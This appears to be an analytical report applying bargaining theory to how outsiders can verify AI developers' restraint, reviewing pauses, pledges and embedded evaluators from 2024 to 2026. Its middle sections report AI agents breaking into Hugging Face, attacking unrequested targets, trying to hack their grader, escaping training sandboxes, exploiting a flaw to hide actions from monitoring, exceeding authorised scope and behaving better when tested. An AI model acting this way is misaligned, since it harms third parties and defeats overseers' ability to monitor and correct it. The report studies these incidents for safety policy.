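Gan finds this problem when he replaces the milder risks in the example with those from his simulation, where a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart isn't believable until month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable. At the original monitoring cost, the pause can then be sustained only until month 10.4. These dates, like Gan's others, depend on assumed values, but they show that an agreement can be impossible at first and become possible later.

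Customers face a less dramatic version of this choice. So far, an outside party that refused got nothing and lost nothing. Suppose refusing costs it k, perhaps because it has built its own software around the developer's model. It should then trust the developer when

p ≥ (l − k) / (g + l).

With g at 2 and l at 3, the threshold is 60% if a customer loses nothing by refusing and 20% if it loses 2. In the second case, a customer whose confidence in a developer falls from 50% to 22% after a failed check keeps buying, because 22% is still above the threshold. With customers like this, restraint could settle no higher than 47%. If they lost 3 or more by refusing, they would never refuse.

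A government that blocks its own developer may lose its lead to a foreign one. In Gan's simulation, a ceiling on risk makes the leading country slow down whenever the monthly danger gets too high. If the follower's programme is ignored, the ceiling cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. If the follower keeps racing, the ceiling raises the total chance from 80% to 97%, because the slowdown comes late and lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. A government that expected a similar result would hesitate to enforce its own rule, and its developers would know that.

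Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the models they judge. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how little access they can insist on. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra before its public release. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

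SecureBio could have refused to assess Astra, but no law required an outside assessment, so OpenAI could have released the model without one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers get outside evaluations but does not require them to.

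Evaluators can also have financial and other reasons to keep an AI company's goodwill. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. Accenture, the consulting firm that provides Anthropic's embedded evaluators, also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies as part of a business relationship. NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

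None of this shows that METR or Accenture has softened a finding, and METR's disclosure makes its position easier to judge. But even occasional softening would weaken developers' incentive to hold back. If evaluators turned 40% of failures into passes, the detection rate would fall from 70% to 42% and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 12%. The trust needed to make developers hold back would rise from 50 to 83.

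### When no concession is enough

A threat to withhold trust has no influence on a developer that expects to be distrusted whatever it does, even if the outside party is willing to carry out the threat. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, made this point about threats in 1966. "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if it implies "And if you stop I won't", since a person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

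Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes coercive assurance from reassurance. In Kydd's game, a player reassures another by showing that it is not a threat. Someone making a coercive assurance admits to being a threat but promises to hold off if the other side complies. A regulator that tells a developer "we will block this model unless it passes, and license it if it does" makes a threat and an assurance, and the developer has to believe both.

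According to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, power makes it harder for a state to convince its target that compliance will end the demands. A powerful state's threats are believable because it can easily carry them out, but for the same reason its target suspects that it will come back with another demand. The paper argues that powerful states therefore need a reputation for restraint, which they earn by leaving alone those that complied in the past.

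A survey of 1,028 Americans tested this in March 2018. Participants read about a crisis in 2025 where China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was militarily stronger in the region, others that the United States was. Some also read that China had kept an earlier agreement to divide another island group with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, participants found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. Having kept the earlier agreement made its assurances more believable. Participants were also more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

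A company's board may not react the way members of the public do, but it probably has the same worry about a regulator. An agency that can close a company this year could still close it next year, so its record with other companies may matter more than its formal powers.

In *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, Pauly (2024) calls the conflict between threats and assurances the assurance dilemma. In *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to his later book, he reports estimates that American threats have succeeded only 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how scholars count. Low rates alone don't prove that assurances were the problem, because states often threaten opponents that were never likely to give way. His case studies are better evidence because they follow what leaders said and believed as each dispute developed.

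Pauly gives three reasons why a target may expect punishment even after it complies, and all of them could apply to an AI developer. One is that the target may face several demands at once. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's government expected sanctions to continue even if it gave up its nuclear programme, because other countries also wanted it to end apartheid. Similarly, a developer that delays a model for safety may still fail to win a customer because of a copyright dispute.

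The target may also face several opponents, any of which can punish it alone. One regulator's approval is worth less if another can still block the product. And a concession may reveal something new and so invite further demands. Iraq's concessions in the 1990s matched what it thought its opponents already knew about its weapons programmes, and its opponents never accepted them as enough. Saddam Hussein concluded that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Iraq was hiding things, but it also faced demands it couldn't satisfy, so each side had grounds for distrust.

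Outsiders can address all of these fears. In the 2015 agreement with Iran, the United States separated its nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy. Before Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, the United States and Britain privately showed its government intelligence they already had, so it would know that confessing gave away nothing new. A regulator could likewise show a developer the incident reports it already holds. But American and British air power helped overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011, and other governments may remember that when offered similar terms.

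*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* finds that threats are useful in many disputes, while explicit assurances are needed only where war would follow without them. A customer that wants the product gains by buying it as soon as the developer meets its conditions, so its promise to buy is easy to believe, but its threat to leave is not. A regulator that gets no credit for approving a good product has the opposite problem, because developers can easily believe it will withhold approval but have less reason to believe it will grant it.

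### How the trap closes

Suppose an outside party will trust a developer only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that the developer is holding back, and it currently puts that chance at 30%. A pass raises its estimate to 53%, so it still refuses to trust the developer. The developer can predict this, and it races because holding back would lower its payoff by 25 and bring no benefit. The outside party then sees more racing, becomes more suspicious, and has even less reason to trust the next developer that passes, even though neither side has made a mistake.

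The solution is to ask for more evidence and say beforehand how much will be enough. Two independent passes would raise the estimated chance that a developer is restrained from 30% to 75%. A restrained developer passes both checks 64% of the time and a racing one 9% of the time, so trust worth about 45 is enough to make restraint the better choice, if developers believe that two passes will earn it. Restrained developers do better under this rule than under a single check that earns them nothing, although 36% of them are still refused trust.

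More evidence can't persuade a customer who is certain that a developer is racing. Suppose customers' trust is worth 60 to the developer, but a third of those customers would never buy. Then only 40 depends on the developer's conduct, which is less than the 50 needed to make restraint worthwhile with a single check. The incentive falls by the same amount if that third would buy however the developer behaves.

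Developers that have made a concession often complain that critics then raise their demands. Sometimes critics do so because they have learned something new. But suppose an outside party is 50% confident in a developer and promises to trust it if it passes a check. The developer passes, which raises the estimate to 73%. If the outside party then demands another concession before it will trust the developer, although nothing else has changed, it has broken its promise.

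Suppose evaluators discover that the model could tell when they were testing it and behaved better as a result. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that this is already making models harder to evaluate. If the check would really have caught only 30% of racing developers, the pass justified an estimate of only 53%, and the outside party is right to ask for another test, which it would have requested at the start if it had known.

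As a rough test, a new demand is legitimate if it follows from facts that nobody had when the original terms were set, and if the outside party would make the same demand of any developer in that position. The outside party should also be willing to relax its demands when new facts are reassuring. If its discoveries always lead to stricter terms, it is probably looking for reasons to refuse.

Even a justified change to the standard makes the outside party's next promise harder to believe. The outside party can limit the damage by honouring what it has already granted, such as a contract that runs until December, and applying the new standard from January. It shouldn't wait if the new facts suggest serious danger in the meantime.

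### Making refusal and trust believable

Published criteria make it harder for a verifier to excuse a favourite that fails, or to find new objections to a developer that passes. The criteria need to cover what happens after a failure, including how a developer can regain trust, because a list of tests alone leaves the verifier free to ignore the results.

Developers may satisfy the published tests and neglect everything else. A verifier can reduce this risk by publishing the standard but keeping the exact test questions secret. It should also allow appeals based on evidence, which can expose false alarms. Appeals based on a company's reputation are dangerous, because a developer that is racing can make them as easily as one that is holding back.

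Graded trust lets the outside party withdraw only part of its trust, which hurts it less than withdrawing all of it. Suppose full trust is worth 100 to a developer, but the outside party depends on the developer so heavily that it would withdraw that trust after only 40% of failures. The developer then expects to lose 40 from a failure, which is less than the 50 needed to make it hold back. If the outside party instead stopped only new contracts, worth 60 to the developer, and did so after every failure, the expected loss would be 60 and the developer would hold back. Stopping contracts worth only 20 would not be enough, even if it happened after every failure, because the loss would still be below 50.

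Independent funding would let evaluators report bad news without risking their income. A government could collect a levy from all developers and let someone else decide which evaluators to pay. The levy shouldn't depend on sales, or evaluators would lose income whenever they blocked a popular product.

Money alone wouldn't have given SecureBio the extra days it needed with the model. Evaluators also need a right to see the model for long enough, so Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If a developer can't shut evaluators out, they have much less to lose by failing its model.

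Several verifiers would make each one less important to the developer and make any one of them easier to replace if it lost its independence. But the effect depends on how the outside party combines their findings. With three independent verifiers, each with the usual error rates, the possibilities are:

| When the developer fails | q | f | Trust needed | Refusal is credible until restraint reaches |
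|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single verifier fails it | 70% | 20% | 50 | 84% |
| Any of the three fails it | 97% | 49% | 52 | 75% |
| At least two of the three fail it | 78% | 10% | 37 | 92% |
| All three fail it | 34% | 1% | 75 | 98% |

A majority rule does better than a single verifier on both measures. In the last row, a developer can hire three evaluators and publish whichever report it likes best. The threat to withhold trust is credible in that case, because a developer that can't get even one favorable report is almost certainly racing. However, two thirds of racing developers will get one. The outside party should therefore choose the verifiers itself and insist on seeing every report. It should also make sure that the verifiers don't all depend on the same developer for access.

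## What developers conceded between 2024 and 2026, and what followed

Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers promised to stop under certain conditions, paused training, shelved a model and gave evaluators desks in their offices. If conditional trust explains any of this, an outside party should have named terms beforehand, the developer should have given something up to meet them, and trust should then have followed. Hardly any outside party named terms, but the episodes still show roughly how much developers will give up and suggest some of the reasons.

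### Promises to stop

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep risks below that level, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. But each company set its own level, and the agreement let them change their approaches as the science changed.

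Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy, and by February 2025 METR could list at least eight companies that had. The promise to abandon a dangerous model is much harder to check. It requires no sacrifice until a model crosses a limit, and the company decides whether that has happened. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted the United Kingdom to make access to models a condition of operating there. A developer that refused would then have lost a market of nearly 70 million people, a penalty it did not face under the voluntary promise.

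Anthropic had made its own promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect race pressure to produce such an exception, because a company with a close rival has the most to lose by stopping.

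Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic, since they bought $81 billion of its shares nine months later. They may even have preferred the weaker promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't check what a company believes, so this promise binds Anthropic even less than the old one did.

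### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) was taking a test when it broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them, as Amodei described in September.

Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning (a training stage in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

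OpenAI paused again in September after another escape. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI's repairs, described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, included moving training into offline environments.

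OpenAI published that account on 23 October, three weeks after it had resumed training. Outsiders had no say in when it restarted and had to take the company's word that the repairs worked. A separate review shows why they might have wanted more. Earlier in the year, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found an exploit that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two testers it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

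A pause after a breach is weak evidence that a developer prefers restraint, because a developer that prefers racing doesn't want its models to escape either. Suppose 95% of developers that prefer restraint would pause after a breach like this, and 80% of those that prefer racing would too. An outsider who saw a 30% chance that a developer prefers restraint would then raise that estimate to only 34% after a pause. Outsiders would learn more if the developer stayed paused until somebody else had checked its repairs.

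OpenAI gave up sales as well as time when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. But OpenAI may have given up less than it seems, because customers might not have wanted a model that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI can still release it later.

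### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei offered outsiders a continuing view of what Anthropic was doing, which a pause doesn't give them. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said that OpenAI would follow.

Anthropic announced on 18 September that its first embedded evaluators would come from Accenture. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that nobody had yet set standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would pay Accenture directly, although it thought the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

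On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting out minimum terms for an evaluator's independence. Under these terms, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools appears to break the second condition.

METR comes closer to meeting the researchers' terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on 15 October that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged legal communications, and can see details of a model's architecture only in some cases. Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can require cuts in narrow categories it fixed in advance, and METR can tell the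 public if it thinks the cuts are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

This is the closest thing on record to a developer meeting terms that an outside party had set. But Anthropic was already talking to METR when the researchers published their letter, so the letter probably contributed little. The researchers also didn't say what Anthropic would get in return.

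The limits on redaction matter because METR had worked under much looser ones. For a separate review that began before the September pledge, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators could still share their main conclusions and say which ones depended on the redacted evidence.

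Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, ETV Bharat reported. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict in arms control, where an inspection can reveal too much to a rival. The embedded team's reports will show whether its narrower rules let outsiders read more.

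METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, which was awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. But the review came out about two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors may have welcomed the news. The review also can't show whether Anthropic slowed down after Amodei's essay. METR's data end in late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and the company delayed its next model later, in November.

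It is unclear whether OpenAI has kept its pledge to bring in embedded evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that by mid-September OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to have embedded evaluators. The bill gives evaluators no access until it passes.

But developers had started sharing more information before the September essay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR more direct access to non-public information than in earlier reviews. Neither the Hugging Face breach nor the essay can explain this change.

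### The White House accord

On 29 September executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems could do and whether the systems followed human intentions, and to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, NPR reported.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised evaluators more access than this, so they gave up little by signing. The other signatories may have given up more, but a company could satisfy the accord with a much less intrusive audit than METR's. Two weeks earlier, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation, had warned that audits would be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public, according to the Associated Press's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

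The government offered the companies a promise to hold off on new regulation for now. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump had already rejected a slowdown. A company that refused to sign therefore had little reason to expect stricter rules, so signing would have gained it little.

### Anthropic's November delay

Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had triggered the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his essay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It had released two earlier that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Actualno, *Страх от загуба на контрол*), so it had new products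 to sell while it waited.

Anthropic also won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work, for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that would require all leading developers to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. The company may have chosen a shorter wait partly because waiting alone could let competitors get ahead, but it may also want to test a short wait first.

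Rivals showed little sign of following. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, Freedom Bunker reported, even though the chair of Google DeepMind had endorsed Amodei's September essay. But releases are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI, and Amodei had never asked companies to stop releasing models. Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

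The main concessions compare as follows:

| Concession | What the developer gave up | Could outsiders check it? | Could the developer undo it? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul promise | Little until a model crossed a limit | Only the published policies | Yes | Many signed together |
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training | Mostly OpenAI's word | It could restart but not recover the time | Anthropic paused some training after its own incidents |
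| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days of training its best models | Mostly OpenAI's word | It could restart but not recover the time | No clear response |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales from an October release | Mostly OpenAI's word | Yes, by releasing it later | No clear response |
| METR's access to Anthropic | Secrecy and staff time | Yes, through METR's reports | Yes, but METR could say so | OpenAI promised to match it |
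| White House accord | Little beyond earlier pledges, for some | Partly | Yes | Six companies signed |
| Anthropic's delay | At least six weeks | METR's team is well placed to | It could restart but not recover the time | Google kept releasing models |

### Who rewarded or punished the developers

Investors' reactions are the easiest to observe, but they were mixed. Olson reported that global markets dipped on the Monday after the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its own delay, by 5% according to Actualno, citing CNBC, or by 15.9% according to WPXI. Investors may dislike a slowdown across the industry but not mind a short one at a single company. Two days of trading can't establish this, especially since Anthropic's shares had just had a volatile first week.

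Altman also put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026. According to Berkowitz, he said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay may have been a large concession, since it postponed a chance to raise a lot of money. But a private company has to disclose less, so it isn't clear that outsiders gained anything.

Amodei's best example of conditional trust is recruiting. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, researchers are an outside party with influence over developers, who compete to hire them and know they can easily go elsewhere.

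But Amodei is describing the company he runs. thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates might praise a practice because they want to look like a good fit for Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Amodei claims only that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect.

Governments seem to have responded more to accidents than to concessions. METR's president gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face breach on 30 September. But when Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump refused, and he was accused in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, of trying to hold back AI in China. After Anthropic announced its delay, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote that laws were better than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban AI too powerful for people to control,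 which would apply to cautious and reckless developers alike.

### Whose interests a slower pace serves

Many critics thought the companies were asking for restraint because it would benefit them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower pace. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would agree on the rules under an antitrust waiver.

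These incentives are real, but they don't show that Amodei was insincere. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was surely sincere and also that his proposals would be good for his business. Self-interest can explain almost any company's support for such proposals, since a leader would like to preserve its lead and a company that has fallen behind would like the leader to slow down.

The companies' conduct is slightly better evidence than their endorsements. Anthropic gave up six weeks and some of its secrecy before any law required it to, whereas a company that only wanted favourable rules could have asked for them without giving up anything. This counts against the most cynical explanation, though not by much if investors reward the company for looking careful.

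The companies reply that a developer that slows down alone only gives its lead to another. Amodei makes the same argument about countries, warning that Chinese developers will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. In November he said American models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

By that estimate, China is a reason to limit a slowdown but not to rule one out. A six-week delay would use up a little under a quarter of a six-month lead over China, but nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company. For now, domestic rivals are therefore the stronger reason not to slow down alone.

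American developers could slow down together, though Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI didn't need a law or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. He also rejected the excuse developers most often give, saying that no amount of competitive pressure from other American companies would justify recklessness.

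Amodei defends Anthropic's effort to stay in front by arguing that a leading company can do more to move others towards safer practices. He concedes that leading also speeds up the field and that a company can still set an example from behind. thezvi doubts that the tradeoff is worth it, because Anthropic encourages others to race whether or not they copy its safety practices.

### Why the developers held back

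Fear of accidents explains OpenAI's pauses better than a wish to earn trust does. Both pauses followed an incident, and OpenAI ended the September pause when it was satisfied with its own repairs. If it had mainly wanted to earn outsiders' trust, it would probably have let them check the repairs before it restarted, and announced the restart when it happened.

Fear of legal liability would have produced much the same behaviour. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of those organisations might have grounds to sue. That risk gives OpenAI good reason to fix the problem before training again.

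Employees also put pressure on the companies. In their July statement, they had asked for a way to buy time if progress became too fast to control, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The leaders endorsed a slower pace within days of an Anthropic researcher resigning with a dire warning about AI. Staff pressure may therefore help explain the embedded evaluators, which were not a response to any particular accident.

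The prospect of regulation is harder to separate from conditional trust, because legislators who threaten a company with strict rules unless it behaves give it a reason to hold back. In September, 51 days before the midterm elections, Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms they didn't choose. Amodei published his November essay while Anthropic was preparing for Democrats to take control of Congress. But legislators never agreed on what would satisfy them, so a company couldn't know how much it had to concede.

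The record suggests that developers will give up days or weeks of training, and some secrecy, when they face pressure from accidents, employees and politicians all at once. It can't show how much each pressure contributed, or that conditional trust caused any of the concessions. It also doesn't show that conditional trust fails, because no government or large customer told a developer in advance what to concede and what it would receive in return.

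Anthropic's decision in January will be a better test of its restraint than any pause that followed a breach. The company says it is delaying for security and alignment reasons, and METR's evaluators are on site. If Anthropic hasn't met its goals by then and still waits while Google releases new models, outsiders will have reason to think it more likely that the company prefers restraint. They should think this less likely if it starts training anyway.
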